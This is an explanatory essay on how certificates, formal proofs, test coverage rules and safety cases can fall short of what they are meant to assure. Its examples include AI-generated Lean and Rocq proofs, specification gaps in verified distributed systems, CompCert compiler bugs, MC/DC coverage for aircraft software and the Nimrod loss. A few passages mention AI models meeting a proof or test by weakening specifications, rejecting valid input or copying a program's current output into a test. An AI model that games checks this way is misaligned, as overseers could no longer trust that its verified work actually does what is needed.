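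Post2Exe could convert 85 per cent of the benchmark's postconditions. People had to review the others, including those about infinitely many values, which a program can't test one by one. The method also needs a trusted program to supply the right answers, which competition problems have but someone commissioning new software usually doesn't.

Good specifications matter more now that AI can produce proofs cheaply. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models Xie and colleagues tested, proved only 13.8 per cent of the programs correct on its first attempt when given the specification and the code. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agents proved all 1,325 theorems for an earlier, 1,007-problem version of the benchmark. They used Lean instead of Verus and could revise their proofs. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost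 $1.20.

This required recasting the tasks again, because each Verus specification had to be restated before translation into Lean. In the benchmark's tests, 658 of the 1,007 restatements accepted every correct case and rejected every wrong one. Most of the others had no suitable test suite or had one that could not finish. Reviews of these, some covering only a sample, found no specification weakened by the restatement. For programs of this size, finding a proof is no longer the main obstacle to a useful certificate, and a weak specification takes no more effort to certify than a good one.

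### Bugs that specifications caught and tests missed

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that tests are weaker evidence than proofs. If a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, the probability that it passes *k* random tests is (1 − ε)ᵏ. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests. Testers can catch more errors by choosing awkward inputs, but only errors they anticipate.

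One example is the binary search in Java's standard library, which for nearly a decade could fail on very large arrays because the sum of two positions exceeded the largest number its integer format could store. A proof would reveal this bug only if its model of arithmetic included such a limit, and Dafny's ordinary integers have none.

Amrollahi and colleagues' main evidence is six real bugs from SWE-Bench, a collection of problems in open-source Python projects. In each case, the faulty code had passed the project's tests. They wrote a Lean specification from each bug report, then proved that the corrected code meets it and the faulty code does not.

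One bug was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A function was supposed to generate derangements, rearrangements of a list in which no element keeps its place. It compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. This made no difference if the list was already sorted. For [1, 0], the function compared the candidate [1, 0] with [0, 1], found a difference at both positions, and accepted the original list as a derangement of itself. The specification requires every accepted candidate to differ from the original list at every position, which rules out this mistake for lists of any length.

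Amrollahi and colleagues knew about the bugs before they wrote the specifications. Anyone who knew about them could have written a test using [1, 0], so the fair comparison is between one new test and one general rule. The rule covers more cases, and the six specifications had a median length of only 28 lines. But the six were chosen for clarity from about twenty attempts, so they don't show how often a specification would catch a bug that tests miss.

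The specifications are also deliberately weak. A function that rejects every candidate would satisfy the derangement rule. Another specification, for a crash in the astronomy library Astropy, requires only that the function return some result without an error. Such rules help prevent a known bug from returning, but a certificate for a new program would need much more. The proofs are also about simplified Lean models of the Python code, so someone must check that the models match the code.

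In a separate experiment, Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write small Lean programs, then try to prove them right or wrong. On 189 tasks, 60 per cent of Opus's programs and 53 per cent of GPT-5.1's passed the tests but were proved neither right nor wrong. Neither model proved any test-passing program wrong, and Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these programs were probably correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the models failed to find proofs than that the tests missed wrong programs. Serbanuta and colleagues' results suggest that newer models fail to find proofs far less often.

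Amrollahi and colleagues accept that proofs have their own Goodhart problem, but argue that, apart from rare kernel bugs, a model can cheat only through the specification. They think specifications are easier to review than test suites because reviewers may disagree about whether a specification captures the intention, but not about its literal meaning.

That is an advantage, but a precise meaning is not always obvious. The condition for the list without duplicates was unambiguous, yet it permitted the empty list. Expert reviewers also missed incomplete postconditions in VeriContest, which wrong answers such as [−9, −8] exposed. A project that adopts proofs therefore still needs tests, and should run them on its specifications as well as its programs.

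## Bugs in formally verified systems

Experts who build a verified system generally want it to work and usually write the specification themselves, so they have little reason to look for a weak specification. Any gap between what they proved and what users need is therefore more likely to be an oversight than an exploit. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) searched for such gaps in three research systems with machine-checked proofs.

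### Three systems and 16 bugs

A distributed system of this kind keeps copies of the same data on several computers, called replicas, so that the service continues if one fails. The replicas follow a *protocol*, a set of rules for agreeing on what has happened even when messages arrive late, arrive twice or disappear. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly, which makes them a natural subject for proof.

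IronFleet and Verdi are meant to provide *linearizability*, which means that clients get the answers they would get from a single server handling one request at a time. Chapar is meant to provide *causal consistency*, a weaker guarantee under which anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Verdi and Chapar were verified with the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), and IronFleet with Dafny.

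Each proof relies on unproved parts. The developers write the specification by hand and assume it is correct. Unverified interface code, called the *shim layer*, connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The proof also depends on the verification tools reporting their results correctly.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, and built a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced false system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also tried bugs known from unverified systems. They found 16 in all:

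| System | Protocol | Lines of code | Bugs in specification | Bugs in interface code | Bugs in verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | MultiPaxos | 34,000 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Verdi | Raft | 54,000 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | Two causal-consistency algorithms | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2 | 11 | 3 |

One passage of the paper mentions four tool bugs, but the paper describes only three, and only three fit its total of 16 bugs. The developers had already fixed two of the 16 and confirmed the other 14, although IronFleet's developers did not agree that the specification problem was a bug.

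### A request that counts twice

A client that gets no reply can't tell whether the server missed the request or the network lost the reply, so it sends the request again. Libraries like IronFleet usually number each client's requests so that the server can recognize a repeat. IronFleet removed duplicates, but its specification did not require it to.

Fonseca and colleagues turned the feature off by changing seven lines, and the patched server still verified. Suppose, for example, that a client wants to add 1 to a counter that stands at 5:

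| Event | Counter in IronFleet as released | Counter after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The client sends "add 1" | 6 | 6 |
| The network loses the reply | 6 | 6 |
| The client sends the same request again | 6 | 7 |
| The client receives an answer | "6" | "7" |

The client requested one increase and got two. It can't detect the error from the response, because another client might have added 1 in the meantime. If the operation were a bank payment, the customer would pay twice.

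The released version removed duplicates, so this gap did not give anyone a wrong answer. But a programmer might later break the feature by accident and assume it still works because verification succeeds.

IronFleet's developers said that they had known about the omission, that linearizability does not include carrying out each request exactly once, and that the application running on top of IronFleet could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code, which helps only programmers who read it. Fonseca and colleagues still count the omission as a bug, because applications generally expect a library of this kind to handle duplicates. Although both sides agreed on what the specification required, they disagreed about what the system was meant to do, and a verifier can't settle that question.

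Fonseca and colleagues used Dafny to expose the omission. They combined IronFleet's specification with that of its counter application and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. They also wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again, an early example of the kind of tool now used to measure specification strength. To disable duplicate removal and still pass verification, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third. A developer had to choose the functions first, and a person must also judge each result, because code that the specification doesn't require may be there only to make the program faster.

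The other specification bug was a vacuous check in one of Chapar's example clients. One user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". The second user's program reads the post and fetches the photo if the post contains that word. The check should have confirmed that the photo was there, but it confirmed that the post was not empty. The program had just established that, so the check could never fail. Changing one variable name fixed the bug.

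### Errors in the surrounding code

Duplicate messages also caused a bug in Chapar, although its specification was correct. The verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the interface code sent packets in a way that could lose or repeat them. In one test, a client set a value to "NA" and then to "Request". A second client saw "Request" and wrote "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivered the "NA" packet again, and the server restored the old value. A third client could now see the reply but not the request, which causal consistency should prevent. Chapar's developers correctly answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but users on ordinary networks need the guarantee too.

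One bug in Verdi could permanently lose data. Verdi saved a snapshot of its state after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed both. Another bug could crash the leading server when a replica more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The function that failed came from verified code. Its logic was right, but it called itself once for each missing entry and ran out of memory, which the proof did not cover.

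Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang. These failures are serious in systems meant to keep a service running, but proving that servers would keep responding was not a goal of either Verdi or Chapar.

The tool bugs were more alarming in principle, because they could let incorrect programs pass verification. IronFleet's build program stopped reading Dafny's output at the error count, so it missed a later message reporting whether the prover behind Dafny had crashed. A crashed prover finds no errors, so any program passed, even one that asserted `false`. The copy of the prover distributed with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries. The fault was in the build program, not in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs, and reordering two checks fixed it. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly testing the tools with a program that should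 fail verification.

### Where no bugs turned up

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and specifically looked for mistakes in how the verified systems implemented their protocols, but found none. They also read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra, leaving out minor problems. Their sample of 555 bugs included 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

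This result is encouraging, but the comparison wasn't controlled. The unverified systems were large products with many users to report bugs, while the verified ones were prototypes that a few researchers examined. Eight months of expert attention is still a serious test. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. An ordinary program goes wrong if its author makes one mistake, but a verified component lacks a property it was verified to have only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier hides a mistake in the code.

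Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) made a fairer comparison in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* by giving verified and unverified software the same kind of test. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct meaning, so if two compilers gave different results for the same program, at least one of them was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

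One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. Version 1.6 mistranslated this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, miscompiled a function that compares −1 with `1 && x`. The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function should return 1, but the code CompCert generated for PowerPC processors returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the compiler's front end, which first reads the program. The proof did not cover that part.

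Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on an instruction that reserves memory. The instruction has 16 bits for the amount, enough for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert generated it with −44,432. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so a user would have seen an error message, not a faulty program. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

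CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to the conversions between number types that had caused trouble. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler had bugs in its middle stage, which rearranges a program to make it faster, and CompCert had none of these bugs.

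Csmith mainly tests that middle stage, and at the time it did not generate programs with text strings or floating-point numbers. The result is therefore strong evidence about the part that CompCert's developers had proved and weaker evidence about the rest. Even so, the result is hard to explain unless the proof helped.

Together, the two studies suggest that proof reduced errors where it applied. It also changed where people find errors, but it didn't necessarily add any to the interface code or the front end, which would have had to be written anyway. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a recent case in which fuzzing, where an automated tool feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, found two bugs in a Lean-verified version of the compression library zlib. A passage reproduced on jmason.ie (2026) traces one to a missing specification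 and the other, a memory overflow, to the Lean runtime, unverified code on which every compiled Lean program depends. It calls the verified code "remarkably robust" because both the fuzzing tool and Claude had great difficulty finding anything wrong with it.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

A fuzz test is a small program that passes whatever input it receives to part of a library while the tester watches for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude turned existing fuzz tests into proofs about every input up to a set size. Anthropic did this with Theorem, a formal-methods company, for 123 open-source libraries in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, which the kernel of the proof assistant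 Rocq checked.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions. Each condition invites a mistaken inference from the word "verified":

| What the proofs cover | What a user might wrongly infer |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points that fuzz tests already used | Every function in the 123 libraries is safe |
| The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | The program gives the right answer |
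| Inputs under 64 MB | Inputs of any size are safe |
| A program with a single thread | The library is safe when several threads use it at once |
| A compiled program for RISC-V processors, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory | The copy on the user's own computer has the same guarantee |
| The patched code, where Claude had to fix a bug first | The version a user installed last year is safe |

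The second row matters most. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, and neither would a password check that accepted every password. The proof covers correct output only if the fuzz test contains an assertion about it. For example, if a test compresses data, decompresses it and fails when the result differs from the original, the proof rules out such a difference for that entry point.

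Within these limits, the project helped users directly. Claude found and patched bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years, because a sound proof that no crash is possible can't succeed while a bug that causes one remains.

A patch can also satisfy the proof but make the library less useful, because rejecting valid input can remove a crash. Yang and colleagues noted a similar weakness in their own measure, crash rate, which compiler writers could reduce to zero by removing error messages and always reporting success. Running a library's ordinary tests after each patch would catch the more obvious cases.

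### Importance and provability

Two points suggest that the no-crash property was worth choosing. Anthropic presents it as a defence against cyberattacks at a time when AI can easily find and exploit bugs. The property came from tests that people had written before anyone planned to prove anything, so nobody designed it to be easy to prove.

Fuzz tests look for crashes partly because a machine can recognize a crash without knowing what the program is for. For the same reason, provers can apply nearly the same property to 123 libraries without deciding what each one should do. Logic bugs break unwritten rules about how a program should behave, so they are harder to recognize without knowing its purpose. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

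Convenience may also have influenced the choice of processor. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a proof about a program for x86 processors, which are considerably harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. His company has an interest in stressing how difficult its work is. Still, a proof about RISC-V instructions doesn't directly cover the x86 version of the same library, even if the source code is identical.

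Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) started from what users need. In *AlphaProof Code*, announced in November, they used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including authentication, which prevents impostors, and forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone later steals the keys. A program can lack either property without crashing. The proofs apply to the unmodified code, but they depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. Writing them took far more thought about the code's purpose than a no-crash property does, and the project covered one library instead of 123.

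The distributed systems raise the same question about which component to verify. Of the 555 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues collected from unverified systems, only 12, about 2 per cent, were in the protocols. Storage on individual machines accounted for 230 and management tools for 160, together 70 per cent. Someone choosing by the number of bugs would have started with storage. Protocols are easier to specify because they have a clear mathematical definition, but their bugs can also be unusually hard to find by testing. The counts don't measure how much harm each bug did, so they can't show that the developers chose badly by verifying protocols.

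### Was there pressure on the proxy?

IronFleet's missing requirement looks like a case of incomplete specification without a Goodhart effect. The developers wrote code to remove duplicates even though their proof did not need it, so they did more than the minimum required to pass. The seven-line patch shows what someone could get past the verifier, but only the researchers testing the specification tried to do so.

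Like the contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, researchers who earn recognition for proofs may also take less care over the code their proofs don't cover. This could explain Verdi's eight interface bugs, but so could the ordinary difficulty of writing such code. Verdi was the only one of the three systems that stored data on disk, which caused three of the bugs. A better test would compare the interface code of verified prototypes with similar code in unverified prototypes of the same size.

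The 123-library project involved more selection, since the total counts only libraries where a proof succeeded. These may well be simpler than the ones where it failed. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also published specifications for targets it could not prove, which reduces this problem because outsiders can look for a pattern in the failures. There is no sign that anyone weakened a property to obtain a certificate. The gaps in the proofs therefore mostly reflect their limited scope, and a Goodhart effect would arise only if people started working towards the label.

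That could happen soon, now that AI has made proofs easy to produce and specification has become the bottleneck, as Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). Keles observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people already use "formally verified" to mean many different things. If customers reward the label without asking which property was proved, suppliers will have a reason to prove whatever is easiest. A no-crash property would be an obvious choice, because it applies to almost any program and no one has to specify what the program should do.

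## Code coverage rules for aircraft software

Aviation regulators want evidence that developers have tested critical software thoroughly before an aircraft carries passengers. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires more evidence the more dangerous a failure would be. For the most critical software (level A), the tests must reach *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). Here the artifact is a test suite, and the checker is a tool that records how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. The suite is meant to expose dangerous errors, but the tool does not measure whether it would.

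A *condition* is a single true-or-false item in a program, such as whether the wheels are on the ground. A *decision* is one condition, or several joined by operators such as *and* and *or*. Tests achieve MC/DC if they make every condition and every decision take both values, and show that each condition can independently change the outcome of its decision. For the decision "A or B", let TF be a test in which A is true and B is false. The tests TF and FF make the decision true and then false, but a program that ignored B would pass both. MC/DC also requires FT, which differs from FF only in B and so shows that B can change the outcome.

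Testing every combination would be more thorough, but the number of tests doubles with each extra condition. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) includes an exercise on a decision with 36 inputs, which has about 69 billion combinations. Running them all at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years. MC/DC generally needs at least one more test than there are inputs, so 37 tests might be enough.

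### What the rule was for

The tutorial, written by people from NASA, Boeing, Rockwell Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. In the process it describes, testers start from the requirements, the written statements of what the software should do. They first confirm that every requirement has tests, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Unexercised code may mean that a test is missing, or it may be code that no requirement called for, which could do something nobody intended. Hayhurst and colleagues call coverage "a measure, not a method or a test", so it was meant as a diagnostic rather than a target.

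If the measurement reveals a gap that needs more tests, testers are supposed to write those from the requirements too. According to the official guidance quoted in the tutorial, tests written from the source code do not meet the objective. Such tests can't reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, because there is no code to base a test on. People who start from the code also tend to treat its output as correct.

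In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report an industry survey in which many developers said that MC/DC was difficult to achieve and exorbitantly expensive. This gives developers good reason to look for shortcuts, such as writing the program in a form that is easier to cover or having a tool generate tests directly from the code.

### A missing condition that three tests overlook

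The form of a program matters even when two forms do exactly the same thing. Consider a program with one decision:

```
y = (A or B) and C
```

A programmer can split it into two simpler statements:

```
x = A or B
y = x and C
```

The three tests TFT, FTF and FFT (for A, B and C in that order) satisfy MC/DC on the split form because they include the combinations of A and B required for the first statement and the combinations of *x* and C required for the second. Hayhurst and colleagues use the same logic and tests to show that fully covering the parts does not guarantee full coverage of the whole.

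Suppose that a programmer later edits the first statement and drops B by mistake, leaving *x* = A. The testers run the same three tests and check only the output *y*:

| Test (A, B, C) | Correct *x* | *x* without B | Correct *y* | *y* without B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | T | T | T | T | Pass |
| FTF | T | F | F | F | Pass |
| FFT | F | F | F | F | Pass |
| FTT | T | F | T | F | Fail |

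The second test produces a wrong value of *x*, but C is false, so *y* is false either way. This is called *masking*. In the unsplit form, showing that B matters requires holding A false and C true while changing B. MC/DC therefore requires a fourth test, FTT, which is the only one of the eight possible inputs that exposes the error.

This protection depends on someone choosing the tests while B is still in the program. If the programmer had left B out, the code would be "A and C", and a suite could reach full MC/DC with B false in every test. The dependable way to find that omission is to write a test from the requirement that mentions B.

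### Coverage of the same program in two forms

A test can exercise a wrong operator because, unlike a missing condition, it is in the code. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage* (Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2008) gives an example in which a programmer writes "(A or B) and C" instead of "(A and B) and C". A suite with full MC/DC on the split form can miss the mistake, but any suite with full MC/DC on the unsplit form will catch it.

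To find out how much the form matters, researchers studied six civil aviation systems, three that manage cockpit displays and three that select flight guidance modes. They generated tests with the highest MC/DC achievable on a split version of each system, then ran the same tests on an unsplit version. The tests reached between 13.6 and 88.3 per cent of the MC/DC achievable on the unsplit versions, with an average of 70.5 per cent. The lowest figure came from a display system made up almost entirely of complex logic, which needed 23 tests when split and 463 when unsplit. Two toy examples lost almost no coverage because their decisions were already simple.

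Splitting can also hide useless code. In one flight guidance system, tests could meet 91.2 per cent of the MC/DC requirements on the split version but only 41.9 per cent on the unsplit one. Many conditions that affected their own small statement could never affect the final result. A coverage report on the split version would have shown little of this, although finding unnecessary code is one reason to measure coverage.

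Coverage is only a proxy, so the more important question is how many errors the tests find. Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, made thousands of faulty copies of four avionics systems, each with one deliberate error. They generated MC/DC suites for both forms and counted how many errors changed an output:

| System | Tests, split form | Tests, unsplit form | Errors found, split form | Errors found, unsplit form |
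|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display 1 | 27 | 450 | 1.5% | 67.8% |
| Cockpit display 2 | 69 | 250 | 85.0% | 88.8% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 68 | 334 | 51.2% | 85.6% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 28 | 63 | 61.0% | 74.9% |

For the first display system, 27 tests satisfied the rule and found almost no errors. Larger suites usually find more errors regardless of design, so some of the improvement on the unsplit form probably came from the extra tests. But more tests also cost developers more money. Gay, Rajan and colleagues conclude that developers have an "economic incentive" to cheat by simplifying the code, and recommend measuring MC/DC on an unsplit version whatever form the finished program takes.

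The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not that anyone acts on it. Programmers also split long expressions to make them readable or to avoid repeating a calculation, and simple expressions are normal in aircraft software. Hayhurst and colleagues' tutorial includes a count of some 20,000 Boolean expressions in level A software from five airborne systems, and about 93 per cent had only one or two conditions. Some graphical modelling tools measure coverage separately for each *and* or *or*, which has the same effect as splitting every decision. An engineer could therefore end up with a weak test suite without trying to game the rule.

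### Tests written for coverage and random tests

A test generator, by contrast, is designed to achieve coverage. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015) compared generated tests with random ones on seven systems. Four were the avionics systems in the previous table. The others were a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station and two parts of a medical infusion pump, one that manages prescriptions and one that handles alarms.

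They made 250 faulty copies of each system, again each with one error. A program called a model checker generated a sequence of inputs to meet each coverage requirement, and the researchers trimmed the results into 50 small suites that kept the same coverage. They compared each suite with a random one of the same total length. They also generated 1,000 random tests and then used coverage to decide which to keep.

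The table gives the median share of errors that the MC/DC suites and their random counterparts found when testers checked only the outputs. The figures for the avionics systems differ from those above because they come from a separate experiment.

| System | Generated to reach MC/DC | Random, same length | Random first, then trimmed by MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% |
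| Cockpit display 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 59.3% | 78.2% | 81.9% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 79.8% | 93.4% | 89.7% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 31.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 15.0% |

On all four avionics systems, tests designed to satisfy the aviation rule found fewer errors than random inputs did. The suites in the first and last columns had nearly the same MC/DC on these systems, within about two percentage points, but the random-first suites in the last column found 10 to 23 percentage points more errors. The suites were not exactly the same length, but purely random suites matched to the two lengths scored within six points of each other, so length explains little of the gap. Suites with nearly the same coverage score found fewer errors when a tool had worked towards that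 score, which is a Goodhart effect.

Much of the difference comes from masking, in which a test triggers an error but the effect disappears before it reaches an output. When the researchers checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, the generated suite for the first display system found 88.6 per cent of the errors instead of 18.6 per cent. Generated tests were often only one or two steps long and tended to change a few inputs while leaving the rest at zero or false. Such tests can exercise a condition, but they often don't let its effect spread. Random tests ran for up to ten steps and varied every input. Gay, Staats and colleagues warn of tools that satisfy "the letter of what is expected in testing, but not the spirit".

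Coverage helped greatly on the other three systems. Much of their behaviour begins only after a particular sequence of events, which random inputs are unlikely to produce. On the docking system, random tests met less than half of the MC/DC requirements, while generated tests met 92 per cent. A tester using only random inputs there would have missed nearly every error. Even so, the generated suites found fewer than half of the errors on each of these systems, so full or nearly full coverage did not ensure a good suite.

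### Errors of omission in an infusion pump

The two infusion pump programs also contained real errors, seven in the prescription manager and three in the alarm system. One error let the pump start an infusion with an empty drug reservoir. Another let a patient who had just received an extra dose request a second one immediately if the infusion stopped and restarted.

Here the researchers generated tests from the faulty programs, as a developer who had not yet found the errors would have to. For the prescription manager, only 1.8 per cent of the tests in the median MC/DC suite failed, compared with 27.3 per cent in random suites of the same length, although coverage had helped on this program when the errors were artificial. For the alarm system, about 94 per cent of tests failed in both kinds of suite, largely because one error at start-up made nearly every test fail.

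These figures give the share of tests that failed, not the share of errors found. A single failure can alert a tester, so a suite with few failures might still have revealed a problem. The researchers could not tell which error caused each failure, so the results don't show how many errors either method would have missed.

Their explanation is more persuasive than the percentages. The artificial errors were mistakes in existing code, such as a wrong operator, while most of the real errors were things nobody had thought to include. A coverage tool can't show that a test is needed for a reservoir check that isn't in the program. The same limit applied in the example where the programmer left out B from the start, and it is why the guidance requires tests to be written from the software's requirements.

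### Requiring an effect on the output

Masking has a more direct remedy. Whalen, Gay and colleagues (2013), in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, propose a stricter rule, under which a test gets credit for a condition only if the condition's effect reaches an output that the testers check. If *P*(*t*) is the output of program *P* on test *t*, then for each condition *c* the suite must contain tests that meet both of these requirements:

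```
P(t) ≠ P(t) with c forced to true
P(t) ≠ P(t) with c forced to false
```

In the split program, forcing B to false changes nothing in TFT or FFT, where B is already false. It changes *x* in FTF, but the change does not reach the output because C is false. The three tests therefore fail the stricter rule, and the suite must include FTT even though the program is split.

Running a modified program for every condition would be slow, so the researchers attach a label to each condition and track whether the label reaches an output. This approximation leaves a small gap between what the repair measures and what testers want to know. For example, if a program sets the output to 0 in both branches of a test on *c*, the label reaches the output although *c* has no effect.

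They tried the rule on the four avionics systems and a microwave oven controller. The results for the split versions, with testers checking only outputs, were:

| System | Errors found, MC/DC | Errors found, observable MC/DC | Tests, MC/DC | Tests, observable MC/DC | Requirements no test can meet, MC/DC | Requirements no test can meet, observable MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display 1 | 3% | 91% | 26 | 236 | 0% | 0.1% |
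| Cockpit display 2 | 77% | 96% | 40 | 43 | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 41% | 98% | 152 | 228 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 55% | 95% | 51 | 47 | 0% | 6.6% |
| Microwave oven | 59% | 93% | 22 | 36 | 1.1% | 31.1% |

Larger test suites can't fully explain the large gains, because the lateral guidance suite found 40 percentage points more errors with slightly fewer tests. Splitting the code made little difference under the new rule. The gain was 2 to 22 points on unsplit versions, where ordinary MC/DC already did better.

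The last two columns show a less obvious drawback. Aviation developers have to justify every requirement their tests leave unmet, and proving that no test could meet it can be hard. The researchers' model checker supplied such proofs automatically, but a developer who wrote tests by hand would have to find another way. For the microwave oven, nearly a third of the requirements would need such a proof.

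In the 2015 comparison, suites generated for observable MC/DC found more artificial errors than random suites of the same length on all seven systems. With the real errors in the alarm system, however, only 40.4 per cent of the tests in the observable MC/DC suite failed, compared with 94.4 per cent of random tests. Observable MC/DC is a stricter rule, but it still applies only to existing code, so tests earn no credit for revealing that code is missing.

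### Coverage as one activity among many

A defender of the aviation rule could fairly object that these experiments test a use the rule was never meant for. A developer who follows the guidance writes tests from requirements, reviews them, and measures coverage only afterwards. Results from automatically generated tests are weak evidence about that process.

In the experiments, the random-first suites come closest to using MC/DC to check tests written from requirements. On the four avionics systems, suites trimmed by MC/DC found between 0.4 and 5.3 percentage points more errors than purely random suites of the same length, and on three of the four the difference was too consistent to be chance. The benefit is modest, but it could be larger or smaller in real projects because random testing is a crude substitute for an engineer working from requirements. Gay, Staats and colleagues also cite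 an evaluation by Dupuy and Leveson, which found that adding MC/DC to tests of a program's functions improved the quality of the tests.

Developers may not follow the guidance closely. Gay, Staats and colleagues believe that measuring coverage after writing the tests depends in practice on the tester's honesty, and that some testers will inevitably use generators to save money. A tester could generate inputs from the code and then look for a requirement that each test might plausibly check. An auditor who saw only the finished suite might find it hard to tell that the tests had not been written from the requirements.

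A good safety record in service would support the certification process as a whole more than MC/DC in particular. Level A software goes through requirements reviews, requirements-based tests and coverage analysis, so the record alone can't show how much each contributed. It would be more informative to know how often coverage analysis led developers to a real error or a missing requirement, and whether their earlier tests had already passed.

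Test generators can be useful if their developers judge them by more than coverage. *Automatically Generating Test Cases for Safety-Critical Software via Symbolic Execution* (2022) evaluates a generator called TECS mainly by coverage, but calls any such measurement "just a proxy" for how well tests find errors. The developers of TECS therefore added checks on the programs' behaviour to the generated tests and confirmed that the suites could reveal faults. Tests that a language model writes from code need the same scrutiny, because the model may copy the program's current output as the expected answer. Comparing its tests with random suites of equal length, using real omissions as well as artificial errors, would show whether they are any better at finding mistakes.

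## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

Several British industries require a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. They rely on readers to judge whether the argument makes sense, whereas a coverage tool can only measure how much of a program the tests exercise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002.

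A safety case works rather like a certificate, but people approve it, and they may check only that it is complete. The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, since 1969. One exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, the year after the fleet's safety case was finished. The Defence Secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and after two years he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, notes that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers and worked in Ministry of Defence premises with some ministry staff, but thinks his conclusions leave no doubt about his independence.

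### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a mission over Helmand Province and had just refuelled from a tanker aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2013) describes what followed in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry. Within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another compartment. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first fire warning the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. They had no chance of controlling the fire because they couldn't reach that part of the fuselage and it had no automatic fire suppression.

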